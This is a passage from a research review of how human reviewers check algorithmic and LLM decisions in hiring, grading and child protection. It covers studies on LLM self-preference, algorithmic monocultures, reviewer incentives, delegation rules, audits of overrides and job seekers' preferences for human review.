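Danish recruiters searching on their own produced fairer lists of candidates than the algorithm did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the algorithm's recommendations first and then searched for more candidates. This is evidence against automating the search, and it contrasts with the experiments in which reviewers copied biased advice. The results may differ because the Danish recruiters also looked for people the algorithm had not suggested, instead of only choosing from its list.

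Jobindex's recruiters chose when to use the algorithm, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed, so the fairer results may reflect the kinds of job involved. The researchers also had to infer gender for more than a third of the CVs. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, which may have made their searches fairer than they would be elsewhere. A fairer list does not necessarily contain better candidates. Few studies measure everything an employer would want to know, and none of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

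These two studies do not show whether people or algorithms are generally fairer. The Danish algorithm learned from candidates' responses to recruiters' earlier suggestions. If men and women had responded differently to certain jobs, it could have learned to recommend men and women for those jobs at different rates. A tool that scores interview answers has no such record to learn from, though it may have other biases. An employer has to test its particular tool against its own recruiters, rather than against an ideal of fairness that neither may meet.

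LLMs introduce a bias towards their own writing, which is separate from any bias by gender or race. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were common and had several LLMs write their own versions. They tested whether each LLM, acting as a screener, preferred its own version to the human one. The major models' bias towards their own writing was between 67% and 82%, where zero means no preference, even after controlling for content quality. Preferences between one LLM's writing and another's were much less consistent.

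Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on applicants. Applicants who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own résumés. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. In Ghana, GPT-4 gave generous scores to LLM-written essays, but this did little harm because the people who submitted them did well on the assessment day. The simulated applicants were equally qualified by design, so a preference for LLM-written résumés could only distort the choice.

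The researchers tried telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its substance. They also tried a majority vote that included smaller models, which are worse at recognising their own writing. These remedies reduced the bias by 17% to 63%, depending on the model and the remedy, so a bias of 82% would still be between 30% and 68%. Newer models have since replaced those tested, such as GPT-4o, so an employer would need to repeat the tests. Having recruiters review each shortlist is unlikely to solve the problem, since the recruiters in the Dutch cover-letter study could not tell who had used ChatGPT.

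### Rejection by every employer

A hiring mistake harms an applicant more when other employers repeat it. Different recruiters may disagree about someone, which gives a person rejected by one employer a chance with another. If many employers buy the same tool, a person it underrates may not get that chance. An employer that compares an algorithm with its own recruiters will overlook this harm, because it will naturally count only its own mistakes.

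*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the vendor trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. On average, the model recommends about 58% of the applicants for a position.

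The employer formally makes the decision, but each position received about 2,400 applications on average, so a person was unlikely to look at those the model had not recommended. Recruiters in such a system can turn down people the model recommends but rarely see the ones it rejects.

The models recommended no position to 10% of the people who applied for four, and to 4% of those who applied for ten. To test whether chance could explain these rates, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often the models would have rejected everyone in a group made up of a different, randomly chosen applicant for each position. The actual rate was higher for every number of applications.

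This doesn't prove that the shared vendor caused the excess. Real applicants differ, and those who are weak for one job are often weak for similar ones. If each applicant has a fixed chance p of rejection at every position, then

share rejected by all k positions = average of p^k across applicants.

Suppose half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection each time they apply and the other half have a 60% chance. The average chance is 40%, so if four random applicants each applied for a different position, all four would be rejected 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% of the time. But if every applicant applied for all four positions, (0.2⁴ + 0.6⁴)/2 ≈ 6.6% of them would be rejected every time. Separate employers with separate recruiters would also produce this excess if they partly agreed about who was suitable.

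The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent fictitious résumés to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment were no more concentrated than chance would predict. But its designers had made the résumés equally appealing, so employers had little difference in quality to agree about. A fairer comparison would follow the same real applicants through employers that used different vendors.

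Some of the repetition clearly came from the shared system. Forty-two models were used for positions at more than one company, so someone who applied for two positions that shared a model received exactly the same score for both. The vendor also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a headache could have those results counted in every application during that time.

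To find out whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had the vendor run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated people applying for jobs related to those they had sought. These applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected by every model below one in 1,000. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

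*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much harm follows from this. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether employers use the same algorithm or different ones, though sharing an algorithm can change which ten. When employers share a ranking and one hires the top candidate, the next hires the second, so an applicant rejected by the first employer may still be hired by another.

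That reply works best when employers rank people and keep hiring until every job is filled. The pymetrics models instead compare each applicant with a fixed cut-off, and someone below it does not move up when a better candidate takes another job. It also matters who is left out, because a mistake that employers share can keep the same person out of work for much longer than separate mistakes that fall on different people. The reply does show, however, that the 4% figure doesn't measure how many extra people are unemployed.

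The same data show why a tool's average results can mislead an employer. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators usually look more closely when the ratio falls below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found that in about 11% of them, the ratio between Black applicants and the group with the highest recommendation rate was below 0.8, and the gap was larger than chance would explain. Those positions received about 26% of the applications from Black applicants. The vendor aimed to remove such differences from each model, so even an employer that buys a tool designed to be fair needs to check its results for each job.

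### When people know more than the model

The evidence for automation is strongest when an algorithm and a person judge the same limited material. In child protection, by contrast, the people making the decision know things that the algorithm does not. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial with teams of about five social workers in an American county. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a team has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and it can investigate only about 30% of the reports.

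For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20. An algorithm uses past child welfare records to predict how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years, and the score reflects that prediction. The teams did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. They also had the current allegation and other information, such as criminal records.

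Children whose cases came with a score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children whose cases did not. The teams did not investigate more cases overall, so they must have chosen cases better. They also did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so the benefit seems to have come from how the score changed the teams' discussions, rather than from teams following it.

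Grimon and Mills analysed the notes that teams wrote during their meetings. Teams with access to the score appeared to pay more attention to facts that complemented it, such as the family's structure and what had changed since earlier reports. The researchers suggest that the score saved workers some of the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to consider the new allegation in light of that history. The gains were concentrated in complex cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

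The social workers may also have been answering a better question than the algorithm was. It predicted how much danger a child was in, but an agency with limited staff needs to know how much a visit would help:

benefit of investigating = chance of harm without a visit − chance of harm with one

Suppose one child has a 30% chance of harm, which a visit would lower to 28%, and another has a 15% chance, which a visit would lower to 8%. An algorithm that orders children by risk ranks the first child higher, although visiting the second prevents more harm. Workers who recognise this should sometimes depart from the ranking.

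For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not test letting the algorithm decide alone, so the researchers estimated how that policy would have performed. They concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm alone would have, both in protecting children and in treating groups equally. That conclusion depends on their assumptions about children whom the teams did not investigate. The finding that the score helped the teams is firmer, because it comes from random assignment.

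Only part of this carries over to hiring. An employer usually wants the applicants who will do the job best, not those an interview would help most, so recruiters have less reason to depart from an accurate prediction. Private information can still matter, especially for senior posts. A manager may know that the team lacks a skill or that the job is about to change, and a model trained on past hires would not account for either.

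### What the evidence from other fields predicts

The studies differ in what they automated and in who decided:

| Study | What the AI did | Who made the final choice | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Interviewed applicants | Recruiters | AI and human interviewers |
| Aka and colleagues | Interviewed applicants and rated their skills | Hiring managers, from recruiters' shortlists | Recruitment with and without AI interviews |
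| *A Brave New World of Hiring* | Scored recorded interviews | Nobody; the researchers compared scores | AI and recruiters, each alone |
| Kaya and Bogers | Recommended candidates | Recruiters, who chose whom to contact | AI, recruiters and both together, not randomised |
| Xu and colleagues | Chose between résumés | An LLM, in a simulation | Résumés by LLMs and by people |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Recommended applicants or did not | Employers, who rarely saw the rest | Actual rejections and chance |
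| Grimon and Mills | Predicted risk to children | Teams of social workers | Teams with and without a score |

None of them randomly assigned real applicants to all three arrangements, as the experiment in Ghana did. Grimon and Mills cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people alone outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better.

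Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most came before employers could use LLMs to read applications or conduct interviews. The later results from Ghana and the child protection trial fit the same pattern.

In most earlier research on human-AI combinations, the AI gave advice about a case that a person could also judge. In newer work, an AI interviewer produces new evidence, which can help recruiters even if they would be poor at deciding when to overrule an algorithm. The employer still has to choose who or what will judge the recorded interview. The meta-analysis suggests that recruiters who saw the scores in *A Brave New World of Hiring* would choose worse than the AI alone, unless they knew something about the job or the applicant that the recording left out. An experiment could test this by adding a group of AI-assisted recruiters to the comparison between the two sets of scores.

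## What does a reviewer need to correct an algorithm?

A recruiter who sees an algorithm's scores can improve on them only by finding and correcting the wrong ones. To do that, she needs information that separates good advice from bad, a reason to make the effort, and the authority to change the result. Researchers have tested many ways of informing reviewers and a few ways of paying them, but have studied their authority much less. Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) point out that regulators increasingly rely on a "human in the loop", although researchers know little about how real working conditions affect that person's decisions.

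### Facts, error records and confidence

A reviewer most needs a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks. To recognise one, she has to know what the algorithm has already used, or she may count the same fact twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, where whether assistance helps or harms depends on the AI's ability and on how much its information overlaps with the person's. Giving reviewers a list of the algorithm's inputs is therefore sensible, but it may not be enough. The Danish physicians barely allowed for the overlap even with a reminder on every screen.

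A record of the algorithm's errors by type of case would show a reviewer where to look. Suppose an algorithm errs on 5% of applications from recent graduates and 40% of those from people changing careers. For her overrides to break even, half of them must fall on errors, which is ten times the chance rate for graduates but only 1.25 times the chance rate for career changers. If one applicant in ten is a career changer, the algorithm's overall accuracy is 91.5%, and she couldn't tell from that figure that the error rates differ. This recommendation appears to be untested in hiring or grading experiments.

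Many systems show a confidence level for each case. This helps a reviewer only if it indicates who is more likely to be right when the reviewer and the system disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and Hou (2026) studied 23 expert players and 16 AI agents over 24 matches of a question-answering game. Players could let an agent answer alone, or see its suggestion and decide whether to use it. People and AI together did better than either did alone. But when a player and an agent disagreed, the agent's stated confidence was almost useless for judging which of them was right. Players were also more likely to keep a wrong first answer when an AI suggestion agreed with it.

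A confidence score can look good overall and still fail in this way. It may be high on easy cases that everyone gets right and low on hard cases that everyone gets wrong, but uninformative about the cases in between. An employer can easily check for this by looking at past disagreements whose outcomes it knows.

### Explanations

An explanation that makes people agree with an algorithm more often helps when the algorithm is right and hurts when it is wrong. To find out whether an explanation helps people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, researchers have to measure agreement separately for each.

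In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online raters to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this work. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences about which the checker was least confident, where its verdicts were right only about 60% of the time.

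Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for raters without help. The quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the checker's verdict was right, and raters did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the checker was right, but raters did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, the fuller explanation did not detectably improve accuracy. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt.

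So the full explanation mostly led people to agree, while the evidence alone helped them judge. A similar display for hiring might mark the passages in an essay that are relevant to each line of the rubric and leave out the grade. Awuah and colleagues did not test this in Ghana, where evaluators who saw a rationale also saw GPT-4's grade. The benefit might be smaller in hiring, because the fact-checkers received quotations they might not have found, whereas an LLM marking up an essay can only point to lines the evaluator already has.

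In a later round, the quotations alone no longer improved raters' judgement of the difficult sentences, and the full display with the checker's confidence made it worse. The pool of raters had more practice by then, and unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%.

### Pay, time and feedback

A reviewer may accept advice that she could have improved on, simply because checking it isn't worth her while. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set this out in a short model. Let A be the algorithm's chance of being right and H the reviewer's chance if she works the case out herself. Working it out costs her effort c, a right decision earns her g and a wrong one costs her l. She accepts the advice when

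A ≥ H − c / (g + l).

If a right decision earns her 6 pence, a wrong one costs her nothing and avoiding the effort is worth a penny to her, the last term is 1/6. She will then accept advice up to 17 percentage points less accurate than her own judgement. At 60 pence a decision, the margin shrinks to less than two points. Making cases quicker to check also shrinks it.

The model gives all wrong decisions equal weight, but an employer can blame a recruiter only for the mistakes it sees, which are mostly bad hires. A cautious recruiter will therefore veto recommended applicants even if the employer would rather she took more risks. The Kentucky judges faced a similar imbalance, and they released more people once they could put some of the blame on a legislature's recommendation. To hold recruiters equally accountable for bad hires and wrongful rejections, an employer would have to judge them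 on a sample of the people they rejected as well as on those they let through.

Holstein and colleagues tested rewards on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence per right answer, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence for each one they worked out themselves. A third also earned 3 pence per right answer, but had a targeted bonus of 6 pence, available only when the AI's confidence was low.

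| Pay | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Accuracy | Pictures completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed behaviour, though not always as intended. With the flat bonus, people often chose to "solve" a picture and then entered the AI's answer anyway to collect the money. The evidence that the bonuses changed accuracy is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report both differences from ordinary pay as statistically significant, using a test that weights participants unequally. But a gap of one percentage point, or about 0.09 standard deviations, between groups of 60 would ordinarily be well within what chance could produce. People on the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by pictures completed gives about 15 right answers each, compared with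 16 under ordinary pay. An employer with a fixed number of applications and no deadline might still prefer the targeted bonus.

Holding reviewers accountable for their accuracy is safer than holding them accountable for how often they agree with an algorithm. The freelancers in Almog's study became less accurate when an HR specialist could see how often they had adopted the AI's answers.

Pay and feedback together don't guarantee good use of advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked about 1,500 Americans to judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could also look things up. They earned 35 cents for every right answer and were told the correct answer after each statement. They were still far too confident, as 29% of the statements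 they called certainly false were true. Practice made them faster but hardly more accurate.

The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's estimate properly would have added only 0.1. The radiologists had the opposite problem. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Nobody has established which group recruiters and teachers resemble. The answer matters for training, because a course on the algorithm's strengths would do little for people who are mainly overconfident.

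### Power to change the outcome

The best-known experiments on authority to change an algorithm's predictions concern small adjustments. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model using the same facts missed by 17.5 percentile points on average. Participants knew the model's average error and had to decide at the outset whether to rely on the model or on themselves.

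In the first experiment, 32% chose the model when they could not alter its predictions, and 76% chose it when they could move each prediction by up to 10 points. In a second experiment that varied the limit, 47% chose the model when they could make no adjustments, 71% when they could adjust by up to 10 or 5 points, and 68% when the limit was 2 points. People seem to have wanted some control without caring much about the amount.

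People who could adjust the model's predictions made smaller errors, but mainly because more of them used the model. The third experiment tested the effect of the adjustments themselves by randomly assigning people to use the predictions unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 points, or adjust them freely. The unchanged predictions were the most accurate. Limited adjustments made them slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance, and free adjustments made them clearly worse.

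So letting people adjust the model made them more willing to accept it but didn't improve accuracy. That acceptance is useful if staff would otherwise ignore the tool. People who had adjusted the model were also happier with the process, and 30% of them later chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had never been allowed to adjust it. But an employer that is free to let the algorithm decide gains no accuracy from such adjustments. These participants had no private information, and the researchers acknowledge that larger changes may help when people have information that the model lacks.

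Sele and Chugunova (2024) found much the same tradeoff. Letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations made them 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm over an equally accurate person, but made the decisions less accurate. Participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were worst. In their summary, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, they add that the tradeoff probably depends on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether the reviewer can see the information the algorithm used.

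In screening, a cap on the size of changes can block both harmful and useful overrides. If Lead for Ghana had let evaluators move GPT-4's total by at most one point, they could have changed the outcome only for applicants with 17 or 18. That would have prevented most of the harmful rejections, but it would also have stopped an evaluator from passing an applicant whom the model gave 12 because half of her essay was missing from the file. A cap on the number of overrides, say five in every 100 applications, would let evaluators fix gross errors and push them to save their overrides for the cases they are surest of. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, 73% of people accepted the model under a similar limit, which let them replace 10 of its 20 predictions. Nobody seems to have tried such a limit in hiring.

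Employers can also ask for written reasons for overrides, as Kuncel and colleagues suggested. These need to be more substantial than the two-word reasons that were enough for Kentucky's judges. If reviewers had to state which fact the algorithm lacked, they would find it harder to answer by habit, and the employer could later check whether overrides that cite such a fact turn out better than the rest.

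Changing one decision does not fix a fault that affects thousands, so a reviewer also needs somebody who is obliged to answer her, and sometimes the power to halt the system while that person investigates. The teacher in Lowell could not alter a state test score, but her district passed on her complaint and the state's contractor then corrected about 1,400 essays. Zhao and Wei separate what recruitment software is allowed to do (observe, recommend, prepare an action or carry it out) from who makes the employment decision. A recruiter who officially has the final say has no power in practice if the software has already sent the rejections.

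An employer could also pause automatic decisions when reviewers override unusually many recommendations, and resume them once someone has found the cause. If reviewers normally override 5 recommendations in 100, a batch of 100 with 15 overrides would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 batches, so a pause would be reasonable. This is ordinary quality control, but its effect on hiring or grading is untested.

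### Ways to arrange the review

An evaluator who records her own judgement before seeing the recommendation cannot simply copy it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this step reduced over-reliance on AI. Recording a judgement first may also give her a position to defend, as it perhaps did in Ghana. The employer benefits most clearly, because it gets a record of every case where she and the algorithm disagree. However, someone has to read every application in full.

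A reviewer who sees only the algorithm's rejections can rescue applicants but can't veto the ones it accepts. The hiring evidence partly supports this design. Lead for Ghana lost good teachers to vetoes and Cowgill's software company lost good engineers, while the company's screeners found most of its hires among applicants below the algorithm's cut-off. The reviewer's workload depends on how many applicants the algorithm rejects. GPT-4 rejected only 13 of the 175 applicants in the automated arm in Ghana, whereas the pymetrics models rejected about 1,000 for a typical position. Rescues can also favour one group over another, so an employer would have to keep count of them. No experiment appears to have compared this design with full automation.

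Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. An employer slips in recommendations it knows are wrong and counts how many the reviewer catches. English examination boards similarly use seed answers to monitor their markers. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true rate is probably between 46% and 74%, so the test needs a fair number of cases. It also needs correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Too many planted errors would spoil the measurement by making reviewers more careful than usual. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent 50% longer on each résumé when they knew that their algorithm was often wrong. The employer or examination board must correct the planted errors before applicants or students receive their results.

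Independent second marking, as in large testing programmes, avoids the problem of influence altogether, and pooling the judgments can improve accuracy. On the 280 difficult sentences in Jain and colleagues' data, individual raters who saw quotations were right 75% of the time, while the majority of about six such raters was right 85% of the time. This was a larger gain than any display produced. If raters' errors were unrelated, a majority of three would have done about as well, since 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84, so the raters evidently shared many of their mistakes. Six readings of every application would be expensive. Employers and schools could afford them only for a small set of cases, and would still have to decide which cases people should see.

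### A rule for delegating cases

Few experiments have tested delegation. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, only three of the more than 100 experiments in the meta-analysis of the same name divided tasks between people and AI based on their strengths. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky have since developed a general rule for delegation and tested it.

Their rule starts from an algorithm that gives each case a probability x that the right answer is yes. The estimates must be *calibrated*, which means that among cases given 70%, the answer really is yes 70% of the time. If the algorithm decides alone, it says yes when x is above one half and no when it is below, so its chance of being right is whichever is larger of x and 1 − x. The designer then measures V(x), the share of cases that people get right when they see the estimate x. A case should go to a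 person when

V(x) > the larger of x and 1 − x,

and to the algorithm otherwise. The designer doesn't have to know why people err. Overconfidence, distrust and laziness all show up in V(x).

In the Wikipedia experiment, when the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right about half the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI alone. The rule therefore automates decisions in those two ranges and sends the rest to people.

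To illustrate the rule, suppose an employer has 1,000 applications and wants to interview the applicants who would succeed. The figures are invented, but the reviewer's record roughly follows the pattern the researchers found.

| Estimated chance of success | Applications | Right decisions by the algorithm | Right decisions by a reviewer who sees the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 270 | 246 |
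| 30% | 200 | 140 | 136 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 124 |
| 70% | 150 | 105 | 102 |
| 90% | 150 | 135 | 126 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 734 |

If the reviewer decides every application, she gets 734 right, fewer than the algorithm's 750. If she decides only the 200 in the middle, the total number right is 750 − 100 + 124 = 774. She also reads a fifth as many applications, which at five minutes each takes about 17 hours instead of 83.

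The answer changes if one error is worse than the other. Suppose that missing a good applicant is as bad as wasting nine interviews, and that the reviewer's 76 mistakes in the middle group are 38 good applicants rejected and 38 weak ones invited. Her mistakes are then as bad as 38 × 9 + 38 = 380 wasted interviews, while inviting all 200 applicants would waste only 100. Under these assumptions, the middle group should go straight to interview, and a person should review the applicants with an estimate near 10%, where it is a close call whether an interview is worthwhile.

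Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested their rule on about 2,000 new participants. The figure for AI alone is calculated from its estimates.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimates | 72.3% |
| People, with one of only three possible estimates (low, middle or high) | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| Delegation, people not shown individual estimates | 74.7% |
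| Delegation, people shown the estimates | 74.9% |

Delegation outperformed both the AI alone and people who had AI assistance on every case. Almost all of the gain came from deciding who handled which statement, since showing people the estimates on their share of the cases made no measurable difference. Jain and colleagues similarly found that sending the 280 least certain sentences, about 15% of the total, to unaided raters and pooling their answers raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. They chose the cut-off that worked best on those same sentences, so a little of the gain may be luck. Accuracy reached 91.3% when raters were given quotations, but these raters took part later and some had more practice, which may explain part of the improvement.

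The rule has to change as the algorithm improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o and people's behaviour stayed the same. On its own, with access to the web, the newer model was right on 86.4% of statements. If people reviewed all of its estimates, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Under the rule, people would handle 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%, and accuracy would be 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points higher than the model's alone. An employer might well decide that this gain is not worth a reviewer's salary.

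In hiring, it is difficult to calibrate the estimates and measure V(x), because both require outcomes at every level of x, including for applicants whom nobody would normally interview. The rule also assumes that people perform equally well at a given estimate whatever else they review, but someone who receives only hard cases may tire, or may get better at them.

Letting the reviewer choose which cases to hand over to the AI would avoid some of this work, but it depends on her knowing her own limits. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated less when they felt more confident, even after accounting for how accurate they thought the AI was. People as overconfident as the Wikipedia fact-checkers would therefore sort cases poorly.

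### Measuring an organisation's own overrides

An organisation's records show how often its reviewers override the algorithm, but not how much the average override improves the outcome. To measure that, the organisation has to follow some of the recommendations that reviewers would have overridden, as Cowgill's company in effect did.

At a screening stage, each evaluator can enter a judgement, see the algorithm's recommendation and then make a final decision. If she rejects an applicant the algorithm recommended, a computer gives that applicant a 50% chance of an interview anyway. The interviewers must not know which applicants were admitted this way. Applicants she accepts against the algorithm's recommendation all get interviews, so their results are already available.

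Suppose evaluators veto 200 recommended applicants, a coin flip sends 100 of them to interview anyway, and 30 of those receive an offer. The vetoes were right about 70% of the time, give or take nine percentage points. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the vetoes help. If missing a good applicant is as bad as wasting nine interviews, the vetoes have to be right 90% of the time. Every 100 vetoes would save 70 wasted interviews but lose 30 good applicants, which is as bad as wasting 270 interviews. In that case, the employer should remove the veto or limit it to the kinds of cases where it gives better results.

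In grading, a senior marker who sees neither the teacher's mark nor the machine's can take the place of the interview. The senior marker grades a random sample of overridden work, and the school counts how often the new mark is closer to the teacher's than to the machine's. The sample should include overrides that raised a mark and ones that lowered it, because complaints will mostly be about marks that were too low.

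The same data can show whether evaluators veto similar applicants from one group more often than from another, and whether those vetoes are worse. They are less useful for rating individual evaluators, because twenty vetoes give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, too wide to tell a good evaluator from a poor one. Evaluators may also take less care if they know their decisions might not count, as may have happened in Ghana. Keeping the sample small and not marking which cases are in it should limit this. Where possible, the employer should also track the people it hires, since an interview only provides another opinion of them.

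### Reviewers who change with practice

An audit in the first month may give the wrong answer for the second year, because people can become complacent, lose patience with the algorithm or learn to use it well. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose comparing evaluators who have had different amounts of exposure by the same date. Here is an invented example for month six:

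| Evaluators | Accuracy in month six |
|---|---|
| Have never seen recommendations | 70% |
| See them for the first time | 76% |
| Have seen them since month one | 73% |
| Saw them until now and have just lost them | 66% |

The *immediate effect* of assistance is 76 − 70 = 6 percentage points. The *habituation effect*, the change that comes from long use, is 73 − 76 = −3, which leaves an overall gain of 3 points. The *skilling effect* is 66 − 70 = −4, so evaluators have become worse at judging alone. An employer that saw only the 3-point gain would not know that the gain had once been twice as large, or that its staff would struggle if the system went down.

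Wang and Baiocchi would get these figures by randomly assigning some evaluators to have recommendations throughout, some never to have them, and the rest to start or stop at different times. Their illustration uses 20 evaluators over five periods. Many trials instead decide case by case whether to show the recommendation, which can give misleading results. If evaluators in the example who see half of the recommendations undergo half of each change, they would score 74.5% with a recommendation and 68% without one. The measured gain would be 6.5 points, more than double the true gain of 3.

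Tossing a coin over vetoes doesn't create this bias, because evaluators still see every recommendation. A firm with four recruiters has too few to fill all of Wang and Baiocchi's groups, but it can toss the coin for a few weeks each year to see whether its recruiters' vetoes are getting better or worse.

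## What do the law and the people being judged ask of human review?

Testing reviewers' overrides shows an employer whether they improve its decisions, but applicants and students may want a person involved for other reasons. A person who is no more accurate than the algorithm can still hear an explanation that the form has no room for, such as an illness behind a missing year on a CV. She can also give reasons for the decision, take the blame if those reasons are bad, and hear appeals.

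Psychologists who study how people judge fairness say people may value a hearing because it could change the result, or because it shows that the decision-maker takes them seriously. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite a 1977 study in which having a say made people feel less unfairly treated even when it did not improve their outcome.

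### What job seekers chose

Wang and colleagues tested both explanations on 1,919 job seekers in the United States. In each of eight rounds, participants read descriptions of two hiring systems and chose the one they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems differed at random in who made the decision and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). They also differed in whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), a human re-review after a rejection (an appeal) and an independent bias audit. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

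| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that job seekers chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens and a person decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 |

Combining the two kinds of human involvement has an effect of 27.2 points, about the same as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The figures are averages over many different pairs of systems, and Wang and colleagues warn that they are not rates of exchange, so the comparison doesn't mean that job seekers would accept 20 points more errors to get a human decision.

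An appeal had practically the same effect when the system's error rate was 30% as when it was 10%, and the data rule out a change of much more than two points in either direction. The opt-out and the audit also kept their value. If people valued an appeal mainly as a way to correct mistakes, it should have mattered more when the system made more of them. The results fit the idea that people want fair treatment for its own sake, but the researchers could not exclude the more cynical explanation that people doubt an appeal would work at a company whose system makes so many mistakes.

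When AI screens applicants first, nobody sees the people it rejects. Yet participants had only a three-point preference for a system in which AI just made suggestions, and that preference was no stronger when the AI made more errors. Many seem to have wanted a person in charge more than someone to check their own rejection.

The experiment fixed each system's error rate, so adding a person could not change its accuracy, as it can in practice. The assisted evaluators in Ghana rejected roughly a quarter of applicants against GPT-4's advice, and an applicant who knew that might choose differently. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals involved no delay or paperwork.

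### Who applies when AI does the screening

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Wang and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Fewer people seem to stay away when money is at stake. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026), 1,191 people in the United Kingdom wrote a short job application and decided whether to submit it under each of four arrangements. An applicant who ranked first in a group of four earned £16, the other applicants earned nothing, and anyone who didn't apply received £4. On average, applying therefore paid more than staying out only for someone with more than a one in four chance of coming first.

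| Who scored the applications | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| A person who saw GPT-4o's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing a person's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.8% | 30.0% |

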